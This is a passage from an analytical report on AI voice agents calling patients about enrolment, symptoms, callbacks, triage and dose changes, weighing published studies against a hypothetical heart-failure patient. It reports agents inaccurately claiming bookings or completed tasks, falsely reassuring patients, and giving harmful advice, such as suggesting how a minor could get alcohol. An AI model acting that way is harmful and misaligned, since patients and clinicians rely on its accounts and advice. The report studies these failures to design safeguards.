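Calling back another day also costs little. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* describes "Angelica", an agent that helps members of a California health plan renew their Medicaid coverage. The plan spent about $370,000 on the software, which has made more than 800,000 calls to 387,000 members, at about 46 cents a call. The plan estimated that the same calls would have cost $2.4 million, or about $3 each, if staff had made them. The plan earns money when people stay enrolled, but eligible members also benefit because they keep their coverage. The interests of programme and patient can differ more in a care management programme that bills every month and may charge the patient part of the cost.

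One remedy is to give a properly recorded refusal the same credit as an enrolment, so that the agent gains nothing by asking again. But the agent might then accept refusals too readily, because closing a case is quicker than explaining a programme, and some patients refuse because they have misunderstood it. In a CHI-Bench run that passed, Claude Opus 4.6 called Ms. Coleman, a patient with heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and kidney disease. When she refused, the agent explained the programme's limits, made clear that joining didn't involve contacting her daughter, and left the choice to her. She agreed, and then disclosed that she was taking her blood thinner only every other day because of the cost, which would not have come out if the agent had ended the call when she first refused.

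#### What respecting a refusal requires

The agent can correct a factual misunderstanding once, for example if Mrs. Doyle thinks the programme would replace her cardiologist. If she still declines, it should accept her answer, tell her how to join later and stop. It shouldn't suggest that refusing will have consequences, pressure her to involve her family, or treat a willingness to talk about her sleep as agreement to enrol. Chen and colleagues list all three as behaviours that make the retired teacher refuse for the rest of the call.

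A patient's refusal to enrol must also still apply after the call ends. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions could ask her again on every later call. Ordinary software can prevent this by locking the enrolment script after a refusal until she asks to reopen it.

She may also be refusing something narrower than the programme. If she doesn't want to talk to a machine, someone should offer her a nurse. If she doesn't want a monthly service, she may still want to know what to do about the four pounds she has gained, and the practice still has to check on her after her hospital stay. An agent that takes her "no" literally and ends all contact would leave her without the care she needs.

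Even after a patient agrees to join, CHI-Bench requires the agent to explain again why it is asking before it raises a sensitive subject such as suicidal thoughts, and to tell the patient that she can skip the question. To check for pressured consent, reviewers should listen to calls in which the patient first refused and then agreed. They should also check whether these patients leave within a month more often than those who agreed at once.

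### A symptom goes by, or the agent reassures her

Suppose Mrs. Doyle does join. The agent asks how she will get to her appointment, and she says her neighbour drives her, although they missed church yesterday because she couldn't get her shoes on. The agent notes that she has transport but doesn't ask about the shoes, which may no longer fit because fluid is collecting in her feet.

There are no good figures on how often this happens in live calls. A lawyer warned Home Health Care News that an agent monitoring patients at home could miss a serious problem, but the case was hypothetical. The nearest measurements come from Meyer and colleagues, whose agents sometimes lost track of one matter when the caller raised the next. The agents completed 56.3 percent of calls with two requests, 34.9 percent of those with three and 23.8 percent of those with four. The calls also differed in other ways,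 so the extra requests may not explain the whole decline. The results are still relevant to outreach because patients with several chronic conditions usually have more than one thing to discuss.

Automated outreach can also fail by cutting patients off. Cohn and colleagues point out that many voice systems allow only a fixed time for an answer. If Mrs. Doyle says "I'm fine," pauses, and then adds "except at night," the agent may record only the first part.

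A second program could search each transcript for any mention of the body, sleep or daily activities that the agent didn't follow up, and send those calls to a nurse the same morning. It would need to search for everyday words like "shoes" and "stairs" as well as medical terms. The agent could also end each call by asking the patient whether anything has been harder than usual since coming home.

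False reassurance is more dangerous than no advice, because a patient who gets no advice may ring someone else. Adams and colleagues warn that patients may treat an authentic-sounding voice as definitive, with catastrophic results if it recommends self-care in an emergency. Whether an agent can judge urgency is a separate problem. An agent can also reassure a patient wrongly without making any medical judgment, by looking for information in the wrong place.

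All 14 agents that Meyer and colleagues tested failed three tasks for this reason. In each, the caller had an overdue instalment on a payment arrangement. The account tool covered only ordinary bills and returned a balance of zero, and agents repeated that figure instead of checking the separate tool for arrangements. If Mrs. Doyle asks about the blood test from her last morning in hospital, an agent that can see only her own doctor's system might likewise tell her that nothing is outstanding. It should say which records it has checked and that it can't see the result, and it should be prevented from saying "everything looks fine".

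### A promised callback never comes

Mrs. Doyle asks to speak to a nurse about her water tablet. The agent tells her a nurse will call this afternoon, but it never creates the request, or creates one with the wrong phone number. She waits by the phone instead of ringing the clinic, which leaves her worse off than if the agent had said it couldn't help.

Before Hippocratic AI added checks, its audits found that its agent told 0.49 percent of patients about nonexistent bookings. Meyer and colleagues found a much higher failure rate in simulated calls. Callers considered their goal met in 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed to do the job properly in 1,122 of them, or 54.2 percent. A caller who was told that her payment was recorded could not check whether it was. The tasks were deliberately difficult, and the researchers work at a company that runs such simulations, so the share in ordinary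 clinic calls is probably lower.

The result shows that patient satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an agent keeps its promises, at least if the survey arrives just after the call. Mrs. Doyle would give the agent a good score at eleven in the morning but a bad one at six, when she knew it hadn't done what it promised.

This is one of the easier failures to prevent, because checks like those Hippocratic AI added for bookings should also work for callbacks. The agent should also text Mrs. Doyle the callback time and a number to ring if nobody calls, and the software should alert a supervisor if the callback is late.

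### A wrong entry spreads

Mrs. Doyle tells the agent that she doesn't take her water tablet on Sundays, but after the call the agent writes in its note that she no longer takes it. A nurse removes the tablet from her medication list. Her cardiologist sees that she is gaining fluid and has no water tablet listed, so prescribes a new one, and she starts taking both. The nurse's and cardiologist's decisions would have been reasonable if the note had been right.

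Documented cases of such chains involve other kinds of software, but they show how an agent's mistake could pass from one step to the next. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that a London patient received an invitation to diabetic screening although he didn't have diabetes. A summary by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had listed diabetes, suspected heart disease and a nonexistent hospital address. He had been to hospital around that time for tonsillitis. According to the extract that Patient Safety Learning republished, he first took the letter for a clerical mistake, but a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test the next day and they went through his records together. NHS officials called the incident a one-off human error.

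Automated outreach can fail when software drops a single word. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* covers a warning from Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, about software that transcribes consultations. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, when the result had read "null demyelination". Healthwatch found that patients were often the ones who noticed such errors.

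Patients can notice an error only if it leads to something they see. In the London case, a false diagnosis led to a letter, so the man could object. But if a record falsely shows that something has been done, the patient may hear nothing. Digital Health's *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors* describes such a case, though it involved no AI agent. Wrong vaccination codes got into English patients' records while practices were sending out invitations. The codes showed that some people had received vaccines, mostly against respiratory syncytial virus, when they hadn't, so they would get no further invitations. The health secretary said there was no evidence of harm so far, but someone who doesn't get a letter has little reason to complain.

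Clinics should therefore be especially careful with entries that stop further contact, such as "completed", "declined" and "no longer taking". An agent's note could show that the information came from a phone call and link to the moment in the recording. A change to a medicine could stay a draft until a nurse or pharmacist confirms it. When someone corrects an entry, the software should list every later action that relied on it. Otherwise the clinic may correct Mrs. Doyle's medicine list but leave the second prescription in place.

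### The patients who are missing

The failures described so far all occur in recorded conversations. Patients who never speak to the agent leave much less of a record, and they may be the ones who most need help.

Some patients never get a call because they aren't on the list. In 2025 NHS England found that 5,261 people had received no invitation to one or more screening programmes, including those for breast and bowel cancer, because their GP registrations were incomplete. Digital Health's *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight* (2025) traces the problem to 2008. According to NHS North East London's *Action Required* (2025), the problem was discovered when a small number of people due for screening got in touch themselves. An agent that called everyone on such a list would miss all 5,261 people, and its call record would show no failures. A clinic can find such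 omissions by comparing the agent's list with the hospital's discharge list every day.

Some patients don't answer. Only about a quarter of RadiantGraph's calls reached anyone, and fewer than a third of WellSpan's colonoscopy patients had a full conversation, even though they had all opted in. People have many harmless reasons not to pick up, but Mrs. Doyle might also be too breathless to reach the phone, too confused to use it, or back in hospital.

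Suppose a clinic's agent calls 1,000 patients who have just gone home, 100 of whom are getting worse. It reaches 70 percent of the stable patients but only 30 percent of those getting worse. These figures are invented.

| | Getting worse | Stable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Reached | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Not reached | 70 | 270 | 340 |

If the agent finishes 95 percent of the calls that someone answers, the clinic can report a 95 percent completion rate. Yet the agent has missed 70 of the 100 patients it most needed to reach, those who are getting worse. About 21 percent of the patients it didn't reach are getting worse, compared with 4.5 percent of those it reached.

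The same numbers can make a useless programme look effective. If the calls had no effect, the patients who answered would still return to hospital much less often than those who didn't, and the clinic might credit the agent for the difference.

Some patients answer an automated call and then hang up. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) reports complaints from UK patients that an AI receptionist couldn't understand them, and that some had stopped going to the doctor as a result. The article gives no rate, and the complaints are about calls that patients made themselves, but a patient who has given up on the clinic's AI receptionist is unlikely to welcome a call from its AI agent. Earlier research that Cohn and colleagues cite found that people who encounter errors early on are less likely to use a voice system later, even if it improves. The patients with the highest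 speech error rates may therefore drop out first, and the agent's average accuracy would then rise because their calls would no longer be included in it.

Trust can also fade. Adams and colleagues expect some patients to stop engaging over time, much as clinicians learn to ignore frequent alarms. Some patients may also trust an agent because they mistake it for a person. A woman who renewed her coverage with Angelica's help told KFF Health News that it had felt like talking to a real person. She was pleased with the call, but other patients might feel deceived when they learned they had been talking to an AI.

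Common performance measures can fail to show when patients give up. Becker's Hospital Review's *Eliminating patient hold times* describes an agent at Catholic Health in New York that helps patients log in to their online records. Its "containment" rate was 54 percent on the first day and later rose to 64 percent. Containment usually means that a call ended without involving a member of staff, so the rate can include callers who gave up as well as those who solved their problem. This matters little for a forgotten password, since the patient can try again. But if a clinic used containment to judge calls after discharge, it would count a worried patient who hung up before reaching a nurse as a success.

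A better report would include everyone who should have had a call and record whether each person was reached, refused, hung up, didn't answer or was never on the list. It would break these figures down by language, age, diagnosis and risk tier. For high-risk patients, a missed call should count as a finding that needs follow-up. If a patient who has sent in her weight every morning doesn't answer a call, someone should check whether she is back in hospital and, if she isn't, phone her or her emergency contact that day. The agent shouldn't be able to close her case as "unreachable" without a person's approval.

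Phoning patients the agent hasn't reached is also a good use of the nursing time it saves. In the example above, a nurse who could phone only 100 patients, and got through to all of them, would find about 21 who were getting worse if she called people the agent hadn't reached, compared with four or five if she repeated calls it had completed.

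## Can an agent judge symptoms or change treatment?

An agent can collect symptoms and apply a clinician's rule to them fairly reliably. There is some evidence that it can judge how urgent a home reading is about as well as clinicians, but nobody has shown that patients benefit. Consumer chatbots have done worse in tests, partly because of how researchers ran the tests. For treatment, the easiest use to defend is adjusting a dose within limits a clinician has set.

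### Three kinds of triage

People use "triage" for three different acts, and an agent may be good at one and bad at another. Mrs. Doyle gained four pounds (just under two kilograms) between Saturday and Sunday, and responding to that involves all three.

The agent first takes the reading from the patient's scale, then asks whether she is breathless, how she slept and whether she weighed herself in the same clothes as the day before. To collect these facts, it has to ask the right questions, but it doesn't have to interpret the answers.

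The agent can then apply a fixed rule set by the clinic, such as alerting a nurse whenever a patient gains more than three pounds in a day. A spreadsheet could do the same, because a clinician already made the medical decision when she chose the three-pound limit.

Judging symptoms means working out why Mrs. Doyle gained four pounds and how soon she needs help. She may have eaten a salty dinner, skipped her water tablet to sit through church, or started to retain fluid because her heart is failing. A two-pound gain in a patient who has started sleeping in her armchair could be more dangerous than a four-pound gain after a large meal, but an alert set at three pounds would flag only the four-pound gain.

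Emory Healthcare in Atlanta uses a voice agent to phone patients and collect their blood pressure readings, according to *Emory Healthcare enlists AI agents for at-home cardiac care* in Becker's Hospital Review. If the reading is high, or the patient mentions dizziness, blurred vision or chest pain, the agent passes the call to a nurse or medical assistant. Over ten weeks it reached 85 percent of patients, and 60 percent of those gave an acceptable reading during the call, or about half of everyone on the list. The agent needs little medical judgment for this work, but the clinic still relies on it to recognise that a patient who says "I feel swimmy" is describing dizziness.

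### Triage of home readings

In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the third act, judgment. They work at AnsibleHealth, which monitors people with chronic conditions at home. Its agent, Sentinel, runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools, mostly for looking up a patient's diagnoses, medicines, past readings, notes and hospital stays. It assigns each reading one of four levels: emergency (contact the patient within an hour), urgent (within 24 hours), monitor (review within 14 days) or not an issue.

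The researchers used 500 readings that 340 patients sent in over 24 hours on a weekday in 2026. Of these, 228 were blood pressures, 195 were oxygen levels and 77 were weights. The patients' average age was 70, and nearly a third had heart failure. Three clinicians, from a group of three physicians and three nurse practitioners, graded each reading. At least two agreed on the level for 467 readings, and the researchers used that level as the correct answer.

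The table compares how well the agent and two simpler systems found readings that needed action within a day. Sensitivity is the share of these readings that a system flags, and specificity is the share of all other readings that it does not flag.

| System | Flagged, of 104 that needed action | False alarms, of 363 others | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 92 | 52 | 88.5% | 85.7% |
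| Fixed thresholds | 102 | 148 | 98.1% | 59.2% |
| Limits based on each patient's past readings | 19 | 22 | 18.3% | 93.9% |

The fixed thresholds missed only two readings that needed action, while the agent missed 12. But the thresholds raised nearly three times as many false alarms, which take up nurses' time. The system based on past readings did badly because it learned to treat a patient's chronically abnormal values as normal. A clinic could reasonably keep fixed thresholds for a few changes it never wants to miss, such as a sudden weight gain in heart failure, and let an agent sort the rest.

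#### The comparison with clinicians

Kim and colleagues also compared each clinician with the agent, using the readings on which the other two reviewers agreed. The agent recognised 97.5 percent of emergencies, and the clinicians together recognised 60 percent. But these percentages come from only 24 different readings, and the numbers imply that all three reviewers called only eight of them emergencies. The agent also called readings emergencies more often than the clinicians did, which reduces the number of emergencies missed. It called 56 of the 467 readings emergencies, and the majority of reviewers agreed with 23 of those.

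In the paper's results, one nurse practitioner found 95 percent of the readings that needed action, compared with the agent's 91 percent, although the nurse practitioner also rated many more readings too high. This contradicts the claim in the abstract that the agent beat every clinician at finding such readings.

The agent was fairly consistent. When it graded 100 readings five times each, it gave 83 of them the same grade every time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.850. When the clinicians saw a reading again, they repeated their earlier grade about 76 percent of the time on average, and one did so only 55 percent of the time.

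An agent that made the same mistake five times would get a perfect consistency score, so the score doesn't measure accuracy. The agent was also weakest in the "urgent" category, where Mrs. Doyle's weight gain would probably belong. Its kappa there was 0.621, and it chose "urgent" for only 45 of the 80 readings that the majority graded urgent.

#### The 17 largest disagreements

The agent rated 38 readings as less urgent than the majority did (under-triage) and 105 as more urgent (over-triage). It rated 17 of those 105 at least two levels too high.

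Two physicians regraded those 17 cases. Working separately, one agreed with the original majority in two cases and the other in one. After discussing the cases, they decided that the agent had been right to escalate in 11 and that the right level for the other six was debatable but higher than the majority had chosen, so they judged none of the 17 to be true over-triage.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the physicians could read the agent's full reasoning before they graded, and a fluent argument for urgency may have persuaded them. They also reviewed only cases that the agent had rated as more urgent than the clinicians did. Kim and colleagues report no similar review of the 38 readings that the agent under-triaged, so the review could only improve the agent's record.

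One of the 17 patients, an 87-year-old woman who had left hospital the day before, closely resembles Mrs. Doyle. She had gained about 12 pounds in two days. Most of her reviewers graded this as not an issue, but the agent called it urgent. One of the two physicians agreed with the agent, and the other thought it was an emergency. The agent did well here, but a simple weight rule should have caught the same gain.

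The original reviewers may have missed it because they worked quickly, typically spending between 7 and 28 seconds on a reading. They had unlimited time, but they were looking at prepared summaries of isolated past readings, while the agent searched the records itself. A nurse responsible for this woman might have opened her chart or phoned her. The study therefore shows that the agent was more thorough than clinicians doing a grading exercise, but not that it performs better than clinicians at work.

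The study also can't show who was right when they disagreed, because the researchers didn't track patient outcomes. All six reviewers were co-authors affiliated with the company, and all the patients were in its programme. The results are promising enough to justify a trial in which the agent's grades affect care and researchers count hospital admissions.

### Chatbots that under-rate emergencies

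Chatbots for the public have had worse results. In January 2026, a team at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, within days of its launch (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The team wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6 percent), the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

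Those 64 responses came from four written cases about two conditions, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of the chatbot's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. The chatbot seems to recognise textbook emergencies but have trouble with ones that are still developing. This is a concern for care management because heart failure often worsens over several days.

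In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but changed how the patient's message was worded and how the model had to answer. On the same four emergency cases, the under-triage rate depended heavily on the format.

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Under-triage |
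|---|---|---|
| Original structured text | One of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One of four letters only | 20.8% |

In the free-text answers that counted as errors, the models advised the patient to be seen the same day. They often added conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a ketone test was high. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then had to fit this advice into one of the four levels and chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who checked two of these answers considered that level appropriate and safe.

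So Ramaswamy and colleagues' figure of 52 percent is a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that it is safe. To follow conditional advice, a patient with ketoacidosis also has to understand when the advice applies and own the necessary test.

Newer models still make these errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 responses to high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. The cases differed from Mount Sinai's, so these results don't show whether models have improved, but they suggest that the choice of model matters.

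### Why the results differ

Sentinel had much more information than the chatbots. It started from a measurement and could look up the patient's earlier readings and medicines, while a consumer chatbot in these tests had only one message. If Mrs. Doyle types "I weigh 154 pounds," nobody can tell whether that is a problem without knowing what she weighed yesterday.

More data doesn't always help, though. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that adding measurements and examination findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 percent. But it under-triaged 56 percent of emergencies with the extra data and 47 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In one asthma case, the chatbot noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because of other findings, such as his ability to speak in full sentences.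 A long medical record could similarly contain many reassuring findings that lead an agent to discount a warning sign.

The studies also used different cases. Kim and colleagues used readings from an ordinary weekday, about half of which needed no action. The Mount Sinai team wrote cases at every level of urgency, including some on the border between two levels. The studies also defined "emergency" differently. For Sentinel, it meant that someone should contact the patient within an hour, while for ChatGPT Health it meant that the patient should go to the emergency department now.

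Another difference was whether the system could get more information before deciding. The Mount Sinai instructions told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let models answer freely, 37 percent of replies asked the patient something and 60 percent made the advice depend on information the model didn't have. An agent on the phone to Mrs. Doyle can ask how she slept and wait for the answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend tests with scripted patient answers to show whether the models use those answers well.

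It isn't clear how much of Sentinel's accuracy came from its tools. To find out, somebody would have to test the same model on the same readings without giving it access to the records. Until then, a clinic shouldn't assume that a chatbot connected to its charts will be as accurate as Sentinel.

### Suicide risk and substance use

An agent that asks the assessment's questions about depression, suicide and alcohol also has to respond to whatever the patient says next.

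In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues (2026) had two psychotherapists play patients in scripted conversations with an avatar that ran on GPT-4o, an older model. Two other psychotherapists rated the replies and found problematic responses in seven of 24 conversations (29 percent) and highly critical ones in three. The highly critical responses all concerned alcohol. In one conversation, a user who claimed to be underage asked about getting alcohol for a birthday, and the avatar suggested that an 18-year-old sister could buy it.

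Some of the problems were omissions. When a user asked where to get propofol, a powerful anaesthetic, the avatar correctly said that only trained professionals should use it. But it didn't address the possibility that the person might be planning suicide, and it gave no crisis number.

The study is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 49 percent. One rater flagged three scenarios and the other flagged four, with none in common. The psychotherapists who played the patients reported no risky or harmful information in any conversation. A clinic therefore can't rely on the person in the conversation, or on one expert who reads it later, to notice a dangerous reply.

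Ramaswamy and colleagues found that normal laboratory results could stop ChatGPT Health from showing its banner with a crisis line number. In their test case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included the normal results. Normal blood tests don't show whether someone will take an overdose. An agent that reads charts will often encounter them, so a clinic should test the agent's suicide safeguards with a full record attached.

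A clear scoring guide can make such tests more reliable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) evaluated a guide called VERA-MH. It scores whether a chatbot notices possible risk, asks directly about safety or suicidal thoughts, guides the user to human help, stays supportive and keeps within its limits as a machine. Clinicians who used it to rate 90 simulated conversations agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's ratings agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81.

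A clinic could therefore use a language model to screen many test conversations with this guide. But the agreement shows only that raters apply the guide similarly, and the clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were. Given the evidence so far, an agent should bring in a person during the call when a patient mentions suicide, and shouldn't decide by itself that the patient is safe.

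### Follow-up calls after surgery

Symptoms are easier to judge when the possible complications are known in advance. Dora, an agent from the British company Ufonia, phones patients after routine cataract surgery and decides who needs further care. The original study, *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, recruited 225 patients at two UK hospitals in 2021 and 2022. According to Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *Artificial intelligence can enhance patient care after cataract surgery*, Dora called the patients three weeks after the operation while an ophthalmologist monitored the call, and the researchers compared Dora's decisions with the ophthalmologist's.

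The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* reports that Dora had a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of 86 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 patients need further care. Dora would flag 94 of them, along with 126 patients who were fine. Clinicians would follow up 220 patients instead of 1,000, but six who needed care would get no follow-up. Whether this is acceptable depends on what is wrong with those six and whether they would call the clinic if they got worse. The review concludes that the results justify further evaluation but not replacing conventional visits everywhere.

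A later Dutch study, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, shows that phone calls can miss problems that cause no symptoms. Dora's sensitivity for deciding who needed care was 100 percent one week after surgery. At four weeks, however, face-to-face visits revealed problems in four patients who had no symptoms. Both Dora and the clinician who reviewed the calls had missed these problems. Comparing an agent with a clinician on the same call would never reveal such errors.

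Mrs. Doyle's potassium could likewise reach a dangerous level without her feeling anything, so she needs the blood test however well an agent questions her. The Dutch version of Dora treats incomplete information as a possible concern, which is one feature worth copying. If Mrs. Doyle doesn't answer the question about her breathing, the agent should never record that her breathing is fine.

### Changing a dose under a protocol

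Finding a problem helps only if somebody treats it. Kim and colleagues point out that home monitoring for heart failure did not reduce readmissions in two large trials, Tele-HF and BEAT-HF. In a third, TIM-HF2, physicians were available around the clock and staff could change patients' medicines, and deaths fell by 30 percent. If the ability to change treatment contributed to that result, an agent that can only raise alerts may achieve little where nobody is free to respond.

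A randomised trial from Stanford, published in 2023, was an early test of automated dose changes. Adults with type 2 diabetes reported their blood sugar to a voice assistant on a smart speaker, which told them how to adjust their long-acting insulin. The assistant applied a fixed protocol that their clinicians had chosen. Patients who used it reached a suitable dose sooner than those who received usual care, but the trial had only 32 participants, too few to reveal rare harms.

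A protocol for Mrs. Doyle's blood pressure tablet might have the agent raise the dose by one step if her average reading over two weeks is above target. It may do so only if she has had no low readings, dizziness or falls, and recent tests of her kidneys and potassium are normal. If any of these safety conditions isn't met, it leaves the dose alone and tells a clinician. It can't add a medicine or go above a set maximum dose.

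This task passes most of the earlier tests for safe automation. Ordinary software can calculate the correct dose from the rule, so the language model only has to talk to the patient and collect the facts. The clinic can test the calculation on thousands of invented patients before using it for real ones.

The protocol can still be wrong for her. Suppose her blood pressure is high because she often skips her tablets. The agent raises the dose, and when she starts taking every tablet, her blood pressure drops and she falls. The agent would need to ask about missed doses, and she would need to feel able to admit them. Her other conditions are also a problem, because a protocol for one condition can't easily allow for all the others. Patients in the Sentinel study had a median of 19 documented conditions.

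Utah's prescription-renewal pilot lets an AI system renew certain existing prescriptions for chronic conditions without a clinician approving each one. The patient keeps taking what a clinician already prescribed, but renewal requires a broader judgment than changing a dose, because the system must determine that nothing has happened to make the medicine unsuitable. If Mrs. Doyle took a prescription anti-inflammatory for her knees before she went into hospital, renewing it now could worsen her heart failure.

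Running out of a heart medicine because nobody answered a renewal request is also dangerous. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent renew listed medicines for stable patients, but stop automatic renewals after any hospital stay or new diagnosis until someone has reviewed the whole list. This leaves open whether the law allows a machine to prescribe.

### The case for removing the clinician

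Two informatics leaders at NYU Langone Health, a New York health system, want to go further. Their hospital's home blood pressure programme already uses an AI assistant, but a human still handles dose changes. In MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop* (2026), Devin Mann, NYU Langone's director of digital health innovation, predicts that in five years "we're not going to have a human doing those titrations" (stepwise dose changes). Paul Testa, the chief health informatics officer, agrees.

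They argue that the decisions follow established guidelines and use objective readings from home. Yet patients can take six to nine months to reach their target, because each of the repeated small changes requires contact with the health system. Mann adds that there will never be enough staff to give all the care that guidelines recommend. He doesn't expect anyone to hire 50,000 dietitians, for example. If the decisions were automated, clinicians could spend their time on patient education, shared decisions and unusual cases.

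The six-month delay in adjusting doses is harmful, but most of it could probably be avoided while keeping the clinician involved. Suppose a patient needs five dose changes, with two weeks of readings before each. That takes ten weeks. If a clinician approves each change within a day, approval adds at most five days, and the total is still far below six months. The delay seems to come from waiting for appointments, and an agent that prepares each change for approval would avoid most of that wait.

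The staffing argument is also weaker for dose changes than for dietary advice. If 10,000 patients each needed five changes and each approval took three minutes, the approvals would take 2,500 hours, a little more than one full-time job, which is a modest expense for a large health system. The case for autonomy is stronger at a rural clinic with no one to approve the changes, because its patients might otherwise get no dose adjustments.

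Guidelines don't settle every decision either. Mrs. Doyle might prefer slightly high blood pressure to feeling dizzy whenever she stands up. Mann would leave such cases to clinicians, but the agent would first have to find out that she has this preference.

How much authority the agent has also matters. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), a report on a workshop about autonomous care, lists both starting medicines and managing them afterwards among the steps AI is beginning to affect. Mann and Testa's example is titration, which means adjusting the dose for a patient who already has a diagnosis and a treatment. Even strong evidence that an agent can titrate safely wouldn't show that it can safely choose a patient's first medicine.

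NYU Langone could collect much of the evidence on titration now, while a human is still involved. It could record every change the assistant proposes, whether the clinician alters it, and which of the two turns out to be right. If independent reviewers checked 3,000 proposals and found none that needed correcting, the rule of three would put the error rate below about one in 1,000. If clinicians were regularly catching patients who had stopped taking their tablets, that would be a good reason to keep clinicians involved.

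## How should an agent hand a case to a human?

An agent should hand a case to a named person who has time to take it, because even a well-timed alert won't help the patient if it goes unread for days. The clinic should decide in advance how quickly that person must respond and who takes over if they don't. Researchers seem to have mostly studied when an agent should ask for help, which also matters.

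*Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits* (Caffrey, 2026) describes a company that pairs AI-supported triage with oncology nurses. It divides the work into five steps: capture, understand, prioritise, act and document. An incomplete sequence limits the survival gains that symptom monitoring can bring.

### After the trigger

Suppose the agent phones Mrs. Doyle at two on Sunday afternoon because her weight is up four pounds, and she mentions that she slept in her armchair. Either fact should trigger an escalation, but a trigger doesn't show whether she needs help now or by tomorrow, so the clinic also needs urgency levels. The levels below are examples, and each clinic would have to set its own.

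| Urgency | Example | Who takes the case | A person speaks to her within | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Chest pain, or too breathless to finish a sentence | Emergency services and the nurse on call | The same call | The agent stays on the line and rings the supervisor |
| Urgent | Four pounds heavier and sleeping in her armchair | The nurse on call | 30 minutes | The backup nurse, then the doctor on call |
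| Same day | Mild dizziness since she started a new tablet | Her care manager, or whoever is covering | Four hours | The team leader |
| Routine | Wants someone to explain a leaflet | Her care manager | The next working day | The team leader |

The agent should send each case to one person, because if five nurses share an inbox, each may assume that another has taken the alert. The software also needs the staff rota so that it doesn't send a Sunday alert to Mrs. Doyle's care manager, who is off that day. Choosing the right person gets harder as an organisation grows. Caffrey reports that Reimagine Care uses a central service to route symptom calls to the right site and clinician.

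The time limit should run from when the patient mentions the problem until a person speaks to her. If it ended when the software sent an alert, almost any system would look fast. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) cites research on surgical wards with continuous monitoring in which staff took a median of over 100 minutes to acknowledge an alert. Those patients were in hospital, so a clinic shouldn't assume that a nurse working from home will respond within half an hour.

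The nurse also needs to know what has happened so far. Luma Health says its agents pass on the full conversation so that staff can step in without starting over. That is useful as a backup, but a seven-minute call is roughly 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read. A better message would begin something like this: "Up four pounds since Saturday. Slept in armchair last night. No chest pain. Didn't answer question about ankles. Expects a call by 2.30." The unanswered question is worth including because the nurse might otherwise assume that the ankles were fine. The message should also use the patient's own words where possible, because changing "slept in armchair" to "reports poor sleep" removes the warning sign.

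The agent should tell Mrs. Doyle who will call and when, what number she can ring, and what to do if she feels worse. It should promise a time only after the nurse has accepted the case. It shouldn't guess at the cause, because she might hear "it may just be salt" and decide not to answer the phone.

If nobody responds, the software should automatically try the next person. The final step can't depend on the clinic's staff, because the clinic may be unstaffed. For an urgent symptom, the agent would have to tell the patient to go to an emergency department. This will send some people there unnecessarily, but it's safer than leaving them to wait. A nurse therefore needs to be on duty whenever the agent is running, including on Sundays.

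### Warm handoffs

In a warm handoff, a human receives a summary and takes over while the patient is still on the line, so a transfer that ends in voicemail doesn't count. The agent tells Mrs. Doyle that it is getting a nurse, confirms her callback number in case the call drops, and sends the nurse the summary. It stays on the line until the nurse has spoken to her.

A warm handoff avoids missed callbacks and lets the nurse hear how breathless the patient is. It is the right choice for emergencies and probably for most urgent cases. For a question about a leaflet, a scheduled callback is fine and spares the patient waiting on hold.

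### Four kinds of trigger

**Fixed red-flag rules** respond to set words or readings. If they run before the language model, as in the booking agent built by Hasan and colleagues, the model can't override an alarm. But that agent's fixed reply doesn't by itself connect the user to a person.

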